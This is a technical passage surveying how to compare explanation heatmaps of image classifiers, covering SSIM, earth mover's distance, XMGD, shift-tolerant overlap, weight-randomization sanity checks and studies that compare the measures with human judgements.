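Faint background heat in only one of the heatmaps lowers the score, whereas empty background in both raises it. Suppose the background is 0 in one heatmap and a uniform 0.02 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a background window c and s are still 1, but l is 0.0001/(0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.2. The same difference of 0.02 between two hot areas would hardly change the score. *Understanding SSIM* traces this to the squared means in the denominator of l, which exaggerate differences near black. Most of a typical heatmap is near black, so background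 heat too faint to notice in a colour overlay can dominate the MSSIM.

The usual constants are C₁ = (0.01·L)² and C₂ = (0.03·L)², where L is the range of possible values. *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts the index to the output of scientific simulations, reports that SSIM's designers called these choices "somewhat arbitrary" and thought the results fairly insensitive to them. That isn't always true for heatmaps. Suppose two heatmaps on a 224 × 224 grid each sum to 1, with the heat spread evenly over a tenth of the cells. Each hot cell then holds about 0.0002, and its square, 0.00000004, is far smaller than C₁, which is 0.0001 when L is 1. The constants therefore dominate the calculation, and the two heatmaps score above 0.999 wherever their heat lies. Setting L to the range the heatmaps actually cover avoids this problem.

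Window size also affects the result. The usual recommendation is an 11 × 11 window that gives more weight to its centre, but *Image Thresholding* (2026) notes that scikit-image, a popular Python library, defaults to 7 × 7. One hot pixel falls inside 49 windows at 7 × 7 and 121 at 11 × 11, so the larger size leaves fewer windows empty. On a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM heatmap, an 11 × 11 window fits in only 16 positions. Enlarging the heatmap to 224 × 224 increases this to 45,796, but each window is then smaller than one of the original Grad-CAM cells and mostly contains a smooth slope created by the interpolation.

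SSIM can also be strongly correlated with squared error. *Understanding SSIM* cites tests on a range of images that compared SSIM without its constants to mean squared error over the same windows and found an R² of at least 0.93. If SSIM and RMSE agree about two heatmaps, the second result may add little to the first.

### Histograms of oriented gradients

A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) describes the edges in an image. To compute one, a program divides the heatmap into blocks and finds the direction and steepness of the change in heat at each pixel. It then makes a histogram of the directions in each block, giving steeper changes more weight. The program joins these histograms into one list per heatmap, usually after normalizing them across neighbouring blocks. The similarity between two heatmaps is the Pearson correlation between their lists. Adebayo and colleagues used this measure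 alongside SSIM.

HOG correlation tolerates small shifts because moving an edge within its block changes little. It compares the shape of the heat rather than its amount. Many versions treat opposite gradient directions as the same, so a heatmap and its negative, with hot and cold swapped, have a HOG correlation of 1 even though their cell-by-cell Pearson correlation is −1.

### Earth mover's distance

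Earth mover's distance (EMD) treats one heatmap as piles of earth and the other as holes of the same total size. Let p and q be non-negative heatmaps that sum to 1, d_ij the distance between cells i and j, and f_ij the amount of heat moved from i to j. Then

EMD(p, q) = min Σ f_ij d_ij,

where the minimum is over all plans that move no negative amounts, take exactly p_i from each cell i and deliver exactly q_j to each cell j. If the d_ij are ordinary distances, EMD is a true metric.

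On a strip, running totals are enough to find the best plan. If P_k and Q_k are the sums of the first k cells in the two heatmaps, EMD is Σ |P_k − Q_k|. The running totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 for A, and 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for E. The differences are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the EMD is 0.6. B, C and D are copies of A shifted by 1, 3 and 5 cells. All the heat in each copy moves the same distance, so their EMDs from A are 1, 3 and 5.

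EMD penalizes gaps only lightly when nearby heat can fill them. Bylinskii and colleagues took maps of where people looked and set a random half of the above-average pixels to zero. This moved EMD only 3% of the way from a perfect score to the score of a uniform map, compared with 30% for Pearson correlation and 61% for SIM.

The same paper warns that EMD can favour a compromise location over a partly correct one. Suppose a heatmap has equal heat on three spots at the corners of a triangle with sides of 100 pixels. If a second heatmap has all its heat on one of those spots, two thirds of that heat must move 100 pixels to match the first, so the EMD is 66.7. If a third heatmap has all its heat in the middle of the triangle, all of it must move 57.7 pixels, so the EMD is 57.7. If the three spots are the dog's two ears and its nose, the third heatmap gets the better (lower) score even though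 it marks none of them.

Some versions of EMD accept heatmaps with different totals. Bylinskii and colleagues' version adds a penalty equal to the difference in totals times the greatest distance on the grid. On the eight-cell strip that distance is 7, so a half-strength copy of A is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 away from A. This puts the copy further from A than C is, even though C's heat is in the wrong place. Scaling both heatmaps to sum to 1 avoids this penalty, but min-max scaling doesn't.

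The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The plan needs a possible flow for every pair of cells, and Bylinskii and colleagues describe the calculation as "quite computationally intensive" because it has to optimise over the whole map at once. A 14 × 14 heatmap has 38,416 pairs, a 224 × 224 heatmap has about 2.5 billion, and the 160 × 240 × 256-voxel brain scans that Tinauer and colleagues used have about 97 trillion. Researchers can shrink the heatmaps first or use an approximation, but shrinking hides any movement within a merged block.

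The fast one-dimensional formula is easy to misuse. A typical software routine takes two lists of values and, optionally, a weight for each value. To compare locations on a strip, the values should be the cell positions and the weights should be the heat. If a researcher passes in only the lists of pixel scores, the routine treats each score as a position on a line, so it compares the two histograms of intensity and ignores where in the image the scores came from.

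| EMD | A and B | A and C | A and D | A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat moved between positions | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Lists of scores compared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |

A, B, C and D contain the same eight scores in different places, so the mistaken version gives a distance of zero between them. Only E differs from A under that version, although E is the closest of the four to A under the correct one. Flattening a photograph into one long strip and using positions along it doesn't work either, because a pixel directly below another in a 224-pixel-wide image ends up 224 places away. A paper that reports EMD needs to state which version it used. Tinauer and colleagues name EMD in the description of their similarity analysis but don't specify the version there.

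### XMGD

Replacing the pixels with a few smooth blobs and moving those instead can reduce the computation. *Quantifying Explainability with Multi-Scale Gaussian Mixture Models* (Rhodes, Bian and Demir, 2024) proposes a measure of this kind called XMGD (explainable multi-scale Gaussian mixture model distance).

The method rescales each heatmap's scores to run from 0 to 1 and places its pixels on a unit square. It then replaces each pixel with s/b points, rounded down, where s is the pixel's score and b is a chosen step size. With b = 0.1, a pixel scoring 0.75 produces seven points and a pixel scoring 0.05 produces none.

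Next, the method fits a Gaussian mixture to the points. This is a weighted sum of bell-shaped blobs, each with a centre m and a covariance matrix Σ that describes its width and tilt. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two blobs is the least cost of turning one into the other when moving heat costs the square of the distance. It has an exact formula:

W₂² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁) + Tr(Σ₂) − 2 Tr( (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

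Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For round blobs with standard deviations r₁ and r₂, the formula reduces to ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + 2(r₁ − r₂)². If the centres are 0.3 apart and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, the result is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.

XMGD then matches the blobs of one mixture to those of the other using the EMD calculation, with blobs in place of cells and W₂² in place of distance. Two mixtures of ten blobs each need only 100 flows. The method repeats the whole procedure on copies of the heatmaps filtered with 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 kernels and averages the three results. One comparison of 256 × 256 heatmaps takes about a minute, so a thousand comparisons would take nearly 17 hours.

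The published formula adds squared costs and takes no square root, so XMGD need not satisfy the triangle inequality. The result also depends on the step b and the number of blobs, and the paper gives neither for its experiments. Fitting a mixture usually starts from a random guess, which adds its own noise floor. The three scales may matter little, since a 5 × 5 filter barely changes a 256 × 256 heatmap and the blobs smooth it much more.

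Rhodes and colleagues tested XMGD on seven detectors of deepfakes, videos in which software has swapped or altered a face. They produced nearly a million heatmaps using four explanation methods (gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT), averaged the heatmaps for each method, and compared the methods in pairs. XMGD gave a wider range of distances than SSIM or KL divergence, which they consider an advantage.

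A wide range of distances is weak evidence in favour of a measure, because random numbers can have a wide range too. Squaring the EMDs from A to B, C and D turns 1, 3 and 5 into 1, 9 and 25, which spreads them out without adding information. A researcher needs a large gap between the distances for pairs that really differ and the distances for pairs that differ only by noise, such as heatmaps from two trainings of one detector. The paper doesn't measure that gap. It also claims that XMGD is more robust to changes in single pixels, but it bases this on the measure's design and doesn't test it by adding noise.

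Their other test is more informative because it starts from an expectation about which results should be alike. They computed the XMGD distances between the four explanation methods for each of three combinations of a detector and a type of fake, then correlated the three sets of distances.

| Combinations compared | In common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet on DeepFakes, Inception on DeepFakes | Type of fake | 0.813 |
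| SqueezeNet on DeepFakes, SqueezeNet on NeuralTextures | Detector | 0.810 |
| Inception on DeepFakes, SqueezeNet on NeuralTextures | Neither | 0.742 |

The order is as expected, but four explanation methods form only six pairs, so each correlation seems to rest on six distinct distances. Even if those six were independent, a correlation of 0.742 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.97. The gap between 0.742 and 0.813 could easily be due to chance. Rhodes and colleagues present the result as a supporting point that could be explored further. They don't report the same correlations for KL divergence, which could produce the same order despite its narrow range because correlation ignores scale.

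### Overlap that tolerates small shifts

Top-region overlap can also take position into account. If a heatmap consists of isolated hot pixels and each moves one place to the right, it no longer overlaps the original at all, although a person would see the same picture. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that counting only exact matches makes explanations look more fragile than they are. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) repeats the concern about both top-k overlap and rank correlation.

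The remedy in Kamath and colleagues is to accept near misses. Let S and T be the k hottest cells of two heatmaps. The usual top-k intersection is |S ∩ T|/k. Let N_w(S) be S together with every cell at most w rows and w columns away from it. The tolerant versions are

|S ∩ N_w(T)| / k and |N_w(S) ∩ T| / k.

For the two hottest cells of A and B, the ordinary intersection is 0.5 and both tolerant versions are 1 at w = 1. For A and C, the tolerant versions are 0 at w = 1, 0.5 at w = 2 and 1 at w = 3. For A and D, they are still 0 at w = 3. So w determines how far heat can move before the score drops.

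The two versions can give very different values. Suppose S is a 3 × 3 block, and T is the centre of that block plus eight isolated cells far away. Every cell of S is in T or next to a cell of T, so the first version gives 1. Only one of T's nine cells is near S, so the second gives 0.11.

Kamath and colleagues tested the measure with attacks from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, which search for tiny changes to an image that alter the heatmap but not the prediction. They made the heatmaps with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. On small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, the attacked heatmaps kept only about 40% of the original top 100 pixels. Allowing a shift of one pixel raised the overlap above 90%. They conclude that the attack mostly moves heat to nearby pixels.

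Part of that rise would happen for any two heatmaps, because the neighbourhoods cover much more of the image than the pixels do. In these 28 × 28 images, two random sets of 100 pixels have an expected intersection of 13%, but an expected tolerant overlap of about 69% at w = 1. Real hot pixels cluster, so their neighbourhoods overlap and the chance level is lower. Still, 90% is less impressive if the chance level is, say, 50% rather than 13%.

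The problem gets worse with the paper's second change, which spreads out the top pixels by skipping any that lie too close to one already chosen. The table gives average results for a standard ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet photographs after small random changes to the pixels.

| Explanation method | Top-k intersection | Tolerant, w = 3 | Tolerant and spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
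| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With 1,000 top pixels on a 227 × 227 image, two random sets have a tolerant overlap of about 0.61 at w = 3. Forcing the pixels apart raises this chance level, because their neighbourhoods overlap less and cover more of the image. LRP's increase from 0.25 to 0.75 may therefore come largely from this wider coverage.

Kamath and colleagues also showed people the original and altered heatmaps for pictures of flowers, and report that 70% of responses agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with ordinary top-k. However, they counted every response as agreement with the tolerant measure unless the person preferred the original heatmap, even when the person found the two heatmaps dissimilar but thought both related to the image.

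The same paper suggests a gentler option, replacing each score with the average over its neighbourhood before applying an ordinary measure. With w = 1, the L2 distances from A to B, C and D fall from 0.87, 1.04 and 1.04 to 0.26, 0.64 and 0.69. D is now slightly further from A than C is, as it should be. The paper proves that this smoothing never increases an L2 distance.

### Distances in a network's feature space

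All these measures need aligned heatmaps, which are hard to get for photographs of different scenes. *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (Pinto, 2023) handles this by comparing a second network's representations of the highlighted parts of the images.

The task in that work was to detect people who try to fool a face-recognition camera with a printed photo, a screen or a paper mask. The method multiplies each image by its Grad-CAM heatmap, so cold regions turn black. It feeds the result into FaceNet, a network trained to recognise faces, and records the activations in the second-to-last layer. If φ is the function from an image to these activations and x ⊙ h is the image multiplied by its heatmap, the distance is

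d = ‖φ(x ⊙ h) − φ(x′ ⊙ h′)‖.

When both heatmaps explain the same image, any difference must come from the heatmaps. Pinto trained seven detectors, each without one type of attack, and compared their heatmaps for the same photograph. The average distance was 0.54 for real faces and 0.52 for attacks, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.14. These distances are hard to interpret without a noise floor, and FaceNet may respond erratically to partly blacked-out faces because it learned from ordinary ones.

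The distance also includes any difference between the images themselves. Two photographs of different people can have the same heatmap, with all the heat on the eyes, and still be far apart because FaceNet learned to distinguish people by features such as their eyes. Conversely, heatmaps that differ only where the image is black have a distance of zero, since multiplying black by any amount of heat leaves it black.

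The triangle inequality gives a way to separate the two causes:

‖φ(x ⊙ h) − φ(x′ ⊙ h′)‖ ≤ ‖φ(x ⊙ h) − φ(x′ ⊙ h)‖ + ‖φ(x′ ⊙ h) − φ(x′ ⊙ h′)‖

The first term on the right applies one heatmap to both images, so it measures only the difference between the images. The second applies both heatmaps to one image. Both terms can be computed directly for the sharp and blurred photographs of the dog. If the first accounts for nearly all of the distance, most of the distance comes from the blur. For photographs of different scenes, applying one image's heatmap to the other makes sense only after aligning the photographs, which this method was meant to avoid.

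## Controlled tests of the measures

To test a distance measure, researchers need pairs of heatmaps whose difference they already know. They can alter a map by hand or replace a model's learned weights with random numbers, which should change its heatmaps.

### Altering maps by hand

Bylinskii and colleagues tested eight measures on gaze data from 39 people, who looked at 300 photographs for two seconds each. They built artificial predictions of where people would look and varied how far the heat spread, where it lay, and how much of it went to each spot, one property at a time.

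A prediction in the right place but with the wrong spread lost more under SIM than under the other measures. Once a prediction no longer overlapped the true map, only EMD still depended on how far away it was. AUC (area under the curve) hardly changed when a prediction marked the right spots but divided the heat wrongly among them. AUC is the chance that a pixel someone looked at scores higher than a randomly chosen other pixel, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

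The test of deleting random hot pixels, in which EMD lost little, also covered lighter and heavier deletion. The table uses the same scale as before, so anything above 100% is worse than a uniform map. Information gain is the extra log-probability that a map gives to the pixels people looked at, compared with a map that only favours the centre.

| Measure | Loss with 25% of hot pixels deleted | Loss with 75% deleted |
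|---|---|---|
| EMD | 2% | 17% |
| Pearson correlation | 15% | 50% |
| AUC | 17% | 60% |
| SIM | 33% | 82% |
| Information gain | 114% | 352% |
| KL divergence | 122% | 391% |

EMD's losses may be small partly because Bylinskii and colleagues shrank the maps to 1/32 of their size before applying it, to save computation. Each cell of the smaller map averages many pixels, so deleting a random quarter of the hot pixels lowers all the hot cells by a similar factor. Scaling the map to sum to 1 then undoes most of that reduction.

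The measures also ranked two simple predictions differently, the gaze of a single viewer and a smooth blob in the middle of the picture. The single viewer did better on Pearson correlation (0.53 against 0.38) and EMD (3.48 against 3.72, where lower is better). The blob did better on SIM (0.45 against 0.38) and KL divergence (1.24 against 6.19, where lower is also better), which both penalize the gaps in the single viewer's map.

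Bylinskii and colleagues therefore recommend different measures for different purposes. NSS in the table stands for normalized scanpath saliency, the standardized map's average score at the pixels people looked at.

| Purpose | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
| General benchmark of gaze prediction | Pearson correlation or NSS |
| Maps meant as probabilities | KL divergence, information gain |
| Finding targets, where a miss is costly | AUC, KL divergence, information gain; EMD if a rough location will do |
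| Cropping or compressing pictures | NSS, SIM |

This advice is about predicting eye movements, and only some of it applies to a model's reasoning. The tested versions of AUC, NSS and information gain need a list of points where people looked, which a classifier doesn't provide. SIM, Pearson correlation, KL divergence and EMD can compare two heatmaps directly. When neither map is the ground truth, Bylinskii and colleagues suggest adding the KL divergences in both directions, but a zero in either map then causes problems.

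They also describe SIM as more sensitive to missing heat than to extra heat. That distinction requires a reference map, because SIM has the same value whichever heatmap comes first, and heat that is extra in one is missing from the other.

### One model, several best maps

Kümmerer and colleagues argue that no single map can do well under every measure, even if the researcher knows exactly how likely people are to look at each pixel. They define a model as the probabilities of where a fixation will land, and a map as the array with the best expected score under a particular measure.

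A two-cell example shows why the best map under SIM differs from the best map under KL divergence. Suppose a viewer looks at a dog's face with probability 0.6 and at the lawn with probability 0.4, and the recorded map shows one fixation, so it is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The map (0.6, 0.4) has an expected SIM of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The map (1, 0), which puts everything on the face, has an expected SIM of 0.6, the highest possible. Under KL divergence, (0.6, 0.4) is the best map, while (1, 0) has an infinite expected divergence because the viewer sometimes looks at the lawn.

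| Measure | Best map for a model with probabilities p |
|---|---|
| AUC | p, or any array with the same order |
| Shuffled AUC, which uses fixations from other photographs as its comparison pixels | p divided by the general tendency to look at the centre |
| NSS, information gain | p |
| KL divergence, Pearson correlation | p blurred as much as the recorded fixations (an approximation for Pearson) |
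| SIM | Found by numerical search; depends on the number of fixations |

Kümmerer and colleagues invented a gaze distribution, drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it, and scored all five maps under seven measures. Each map scored best under the measures it was made for. A benchmark that scores one map per model can therefore rank a model low just because its map has the wrong form for the measure used.

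Heatmaps from classifiers have the same problem. If someone blurs one copy of a heatmap and evens out the scores of another, the copies will be some distance apart even though they come from the same model and photograph. The remedy is harder to apply here because a classifier's heatmap isn't a prediction of anything, so there is no p from which to derive a separate map for each measure. Researchers can at least smooth and scale both heatmaps in the same way before comparing them.

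### Randomizing a model's weights

In the parameter randomization test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random values, the heatmaps from guided backpropagation persisted. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a photograph classifier, and on smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomizes a trained model's weights in two ways. The cascading version works down from the output and leaves each block randomized, which takes 17 steps on Inception v3. The independent version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained. The paper compares every new heatmap with the original by signed and absolute Spearman correlation, and for photographs also by SSIM and HOG correlation.

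They also trained networks on shuffled labels until each had memorized more than 95% of its training examples. These networks could only guess on new examples, and their heatmaps should also differ from those of a network trained on real labels. Gradient heatmaps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the measure treated sign. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3 from the top layer down, the signed Spearman correlation for both methods fell to zero almost immediately. The absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and the gradient histograms still indicated similarity, and a person could still make out the bird in the heatmap after several blocks had been randomized.

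The input explains much of this. Both methods multiply by the pixel values (integrated gradients does so after subtracting a baseline, usually black), so a black pixel gets a score of zero from any model. Suppose a share e of the pixels is black, the others are equally bright, and the two models' gradients are unrelated random numbers, as often positive as negative. The signed correlation is then 0 on average. Taking absolute values puts every black pixel below every bright one in both heatmaps, and with average ranks for ties the expected Spearman correlation is

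ρ = 3e / (3e + (1 − e)²).

The absolute Spearman correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are, although the two models have nothing in common. It is therefore almost uninformative about these methods on pictures of white digits. The signed correlation avoids this problem.

Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but its SSIM was among the highest in the chart, along with those of guided backpropagation and a combination of the two, both of which fail. Empty background shared by the heatmaps may have raised Grad-CAM's SSIM.

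The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some of the measures in the study registered a difference even though the heatmaps looked much alike before and after randomization. Someone looking at the overlays would then disagree with someone relying on the measures about whether the explanation method had passed.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the cascading test with Spearman correlation and SSIM, and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass responds to randomization. Whether a method passes also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed form of guided backpropagation to several object detectors. The method passed on EfficientDet-D0, where the heatmaps turned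 into noise, but failed on another network.

### Noise passes the test

Many researchers later used the randomization test to rank explanation methods, treating the lowest similarity after randomization as the best result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that this ranking conflicts with the results of faithfulness tests. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 regions that each heatmap ranked highest with blurred patches and tracked the fall in the class score. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP identified the important regions much better than plain gradients did, even though plain gradients scored better in the randomization test.

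One reason is that the measures give noise the best possible result. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM by looking at its covariance term. If two heatmaps have no covariance in a window, and the covariance cannot be negative, the absolute value of SSIM there is at its minimum and no greater than

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps in the window. With variances of 0.01 and the usual C₂ of 0.0009, that is 0.04. An explanation method that ignored the model and printed fresh random numbers each time would score about this low, and would look extremely sensitive to the model's weights.

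The same holds for Spearman correlation, where unrelated ranks give 0. It also holds for mean squared error after dividing each heatmap by its root mean square:

mean squared difference = 2 − 2 × (average of the products of matching cells).

Two unrelated heatmaps whose scores average zero have a distance of 2. In experiments by Binder and colleagues, plain gradients and integrated gradients came close to that value. Gradients of deep networks look noisy even when the network is fully trained, so part of this good result may come from the noise rather than from the gradients depending on what the network learned.

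To calibrate their scale, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps of 50 photographs with random arrays. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. They used this result to check that high values are meaningful, but it also means that a low value can't distinguish a heatmap that changed with the model from one that was noise all along.

Noise can distort a ranking of explanation methods. Suppose a heatmap has a correlation of 0.6 with its counterpart after randomization, and a second explanation method produces the same heatmaps but adds independent noise of equal variance to each. The noise doubles the variance of each heatmap but does not change their covariance, so the correlation drops to 0.3. The second method appears twice as good only because its heatmaps are noisier.

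A noise floor can correct for this in some cases. Two noisy heatmaps of the unchanged model would have a correlation of 0.5, and dividing 0.3 by 0.5 recovers the 0.6. For a method like LIME, which draws random samples, a researcher can measure the noise floor by running it twice. A gradient heatmap is identical on every run, however grainy it looks, so a second run can't measure its noise. The researcher would have to add slight noise to the photograph instead, which assumes that the added noise doesn't change which evidence the model uses.

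*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied parameter randomization to a method that computes heatmaps from 1,000 masks, and concluded from low Spearman correlations that the heatmaps depend heavily on the model. If each run draws new masks, some of the drop in correlation is sampling noise. The correlation between two runs on the trained model would provide such a floor and show how much of the drop is noise.

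### What survives randomization

Binder and colleagues also argue that some similarity between heatmaps is correct under cascading randomization. The randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. During that time the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomized upper part. If φ ignores a pixel, no g can respond to it, so a faithful heatmap must give that pixel no relevance both before and after randomization.

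Binder and colleagues illustrated this by keeping the first 12 layers of the classifier VGG-16 and randomizing the rest. LRP heatmaps for five different sets of random weights still highlighted the outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick, and showed little relevance in the grass and a lake.

Strong activations in the last trained layer also tend to survive. Take two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least five times as strong as the other's, and feed both into a neuron with random weights that average zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is

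½ − arctan(5)/π ≈ 0.06.

So the regions that excite the trained layers usually remain hot in heatmaps that follow contributions, whatever random numbers sit above them.

Randomizing the weights of a single layer barely changes the output of some networks. In a residual network such as ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals past each pair of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the output, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original scores. They used LRP to split the heatmap into the part that came through the skip connection, which hardly changed, and the weaker part that came through the randomized layer, which changed a lot.

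They propose either measuring the change only on pixels to which the trained lower layers respond, or removing whatever passes through skip connections and testing the remainder. They concede that both repairs are hard to define formally or need tailoring to each type of network. They also suggest that randomizing from the input instead of the output might work better, because it destroys the strong activations early. They advise using the existing test to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

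Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the faithfulness test also has weaknesses. Blurred patches make a photograph implausible, and a different kind of patch would give different scores. A method that only outlines objects could also do well on the test, since the objects in ImageNet photographs are usually what the classifier needs. That would explain how guided backpropagation can find important regions while hardly depending on the weights.

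### Similar heatmaps from different calculations

If some similarity after randomization is legitimate, it would be useful to measure how much the calculation behind the heatmap changed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a way to do this. It describes the backward pass of gradients and of a family of LRP rules as a game in which two players move from the output to the input, one neuron at a time. Their strategies give each path through the network a probability. A heatmap shows only how much weight reaches each pixel, with one player's share counted as negative, and not which paths the weight took.

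For two calculations with path probabilities Π_A and Π_B, the paper uses the Hellinger distance:

H = √( 1 − Σ √(Π_A(path) · Π_B(path)) )

H is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if the calculations have no path in common. Suppose a pixel connects to the output through two hidden neurons. Model A sends everything through the first neuron, and model B sends everything through the second. The heatmaps are identical because the pixel gets all the heat in both, but H is 1 because every product in the sum is zero.

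The paper repeated the cascading test with both kinds of comparison. H jumped when the first layer was randomized, then levelled off near its value for a fully random network. The heatmaps kept more of their structure. With every layer randomized, heatmaps from one LRP rule on a vision transformer still had an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.454 with the originals and a gradient-histogram correlation of 0.469. For another rule on VGG-16, the correlations were 0.341 and 0.457.

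Across images, H was almost uncorrelated with the similarity of the heatmaps (Spearman correlations between −0.19 and 0.19), so the images whose heatmaps changed least were not reliably those whose calculations changed least. This may partly be a ceiling effect. If H is close to its random level for every image, it varies little, which would weaken any correlation.

H isn't a neutral standard either, because it treats each neuron as a fixed place. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the paths but leaves every output and heatmap the same. Two separately trained networks could therefore have a high H while doing equivalent calculations. This matters less in the cascading test, since the untouched layers keep their neurons in place. According to the paper, other games could represent the same network and might give other insights.

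### Testing the measure instead of the explanation

The result of a randomization test depends on the network, the explanation method and the measure. A researcher can isolate the measure's effect by using a linear model, whose gradient heatmap is its weights. If a second linear model has independently drawn random weights, the two heatmaps are unrelated by construction, and each measure's value for them marks the "unrelated" end of its scale.

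The measures give very different values for two unrelated heatmaps. For two long, independent lists of weights drawn from a bell curve around zero, Pearson and Spearman correlation are both close to 0. On the absolute values of those weights, SIM is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and EMD is small because the heat in both maps is spread evenly over the grid, so none of it has to move far. Noisy methods that do well under SSIM and Spearman correlation could therefore do badly under EMD on the same heatmaps.

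Randomization can also expose a measure that misses a change, as SSIM seems to have done with Grad-CAM. But it can't show whether a measure's intermediate values are right. After a researcher resets half the layers of Inception v3, nobody knows how far the heatmap should have moved, so a correlation of 0.5 can't be checked against a correct answer. Altering maps by hand makes the size of the change known. If a researcher shifts one spot by five pixels and another by ten, a measure of displacement should give twice the distance for the second.

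## Studies that check the measures against human judgement

Another way to check a distance measure is to ask people whether two heatmaps a small distance apart look alike. This check matters when people will look at the heatmaps, such as when a doctor compares the explanations for a scan before and after processing. It matters less when a researcher only wants to know whether two models use the same evidence, because a colour overlay can hide large differences. For example, if 50 cells of a heatmap score 1 and the other 950 score 0.05, the 950 cells look faint but hold almost half the total heat.

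### People comparing pairs of maps

The most direct tests used maps that predict where people will look, not explanations of a classifier. In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 16 people a map of recorded gaze and two predictions of it, and asked which prediction was more similar to the recording. Each person answered 8,400 questions about 400 photographs. At least ten of the 16 gave the same answer to 79.5% of the questions. Random guessing would have produced that much agreement on about 45%.

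In *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric*, Gide and Karam (2017) asked 16 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely a predicted map resembled the recorded one. The study used 228 pairs of maps from 12 photographs.

| Measure | Choices predicted, Xia and colleagues (50 photographs; chance is 50%) | Spearman correlation with ratings, Gide and Karam |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled AUC | 71.6% | 0.55 |
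| NSS | 57.9% | 0.76 |
| AUC | 56.5% | 0.59 |
| Pearson correlation | 55.9% | 0.75 |
| SIM | 50.9% | 0.59 |
| KL divergence | 48.1% | not tested |
| EMD | 47.9% | 0.45 |

Shuffled AUC did best in the first study but worse than Pearson correlation in the second. The way the maps were displayed may explain some of the difference. Xia and colleagues showed grey maps after histogram equalization, which makes a cell's brightness depend on its rank rather than its score. Their participants couldn't see how much higher one region scored than another, which is information that Pearson correlation, SIM, KL divergence and EMD all use. Gide and Karam used a colour scale that preserved the scores.

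The choice of maps may also have favoured shuffled AUC. Xia and colleagues included the same average gaze map for every photograph as one of their seven predictions, and participants usually preferred the map it was compared with. Most of the other measures tend to give high scores to such an average map because people often look at the centre of a picture, but shuffled AUC corrects for this.

EMD came last in both columns, although it is the only measure in the table that tracks how far heat has moved. Participants in the first study tended to rank fuzzy maps low, while EMD can give a better score to a map that puts its heat between the right spots. The participants said the overlap of the hottest and coldest regions mattered most, followed by compact heat, a clean background, and the number and shape of the hot regions. Yet the only measure in Gide and Karam that reduced the recorded map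 to a top region, a weighted F score, had the lowest correlation with the ratings (0.31).

The ratings in Gide and Karam's study also partly reflect the instructions, which told participants to look at whether the hottest places matched and whether there was heat where there should be none. Bylinskii and colleagues caution that human perception may naturally favour some properties of a map over others. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) found such an effect when people judged how well a classifier's heatmap matched an image. The display style changed their answers, and they judged maps with nearly all-or-nothing scores more favourably.

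Xia and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict their participants' choices. Its accuracy was 88.8% on the 50 test photographs, and between 78% and 87% on comparisons involving a gaze-prediction model left out of its training. This suggests that people's judgements follow a pattern that the standard formulas don't capture, at least for this display.

A comparable study of pairs of classifier heatmaps is hard to find and may not exist yet. *Structure-measure* (2017) offers a possible design from research on maps that outline objects. It picked cases where two measures disagreed about which map was closest to the correct outline, then asked viewers to choose between the two maps the measures preferred. A study of explanation heatmaps could do the same, so that viewers wouldn't have to judge pairs that the measures already rank alike.

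### Twelve distances and 17 chihuahuas

Costa and colleagues tested distances on heatmaps that explain a classifier, though nobody in their study judged how similar two heatmaps were. They took 20 photographs of chihuahuas from ImageNet and kept the 17 that a ResNet50 classified correctly. Fifty people drew a box around the dog in each one. The researchers then made a human map by counting the boxes that covered each pixel and rescaling the counts to run from 0 to 1.

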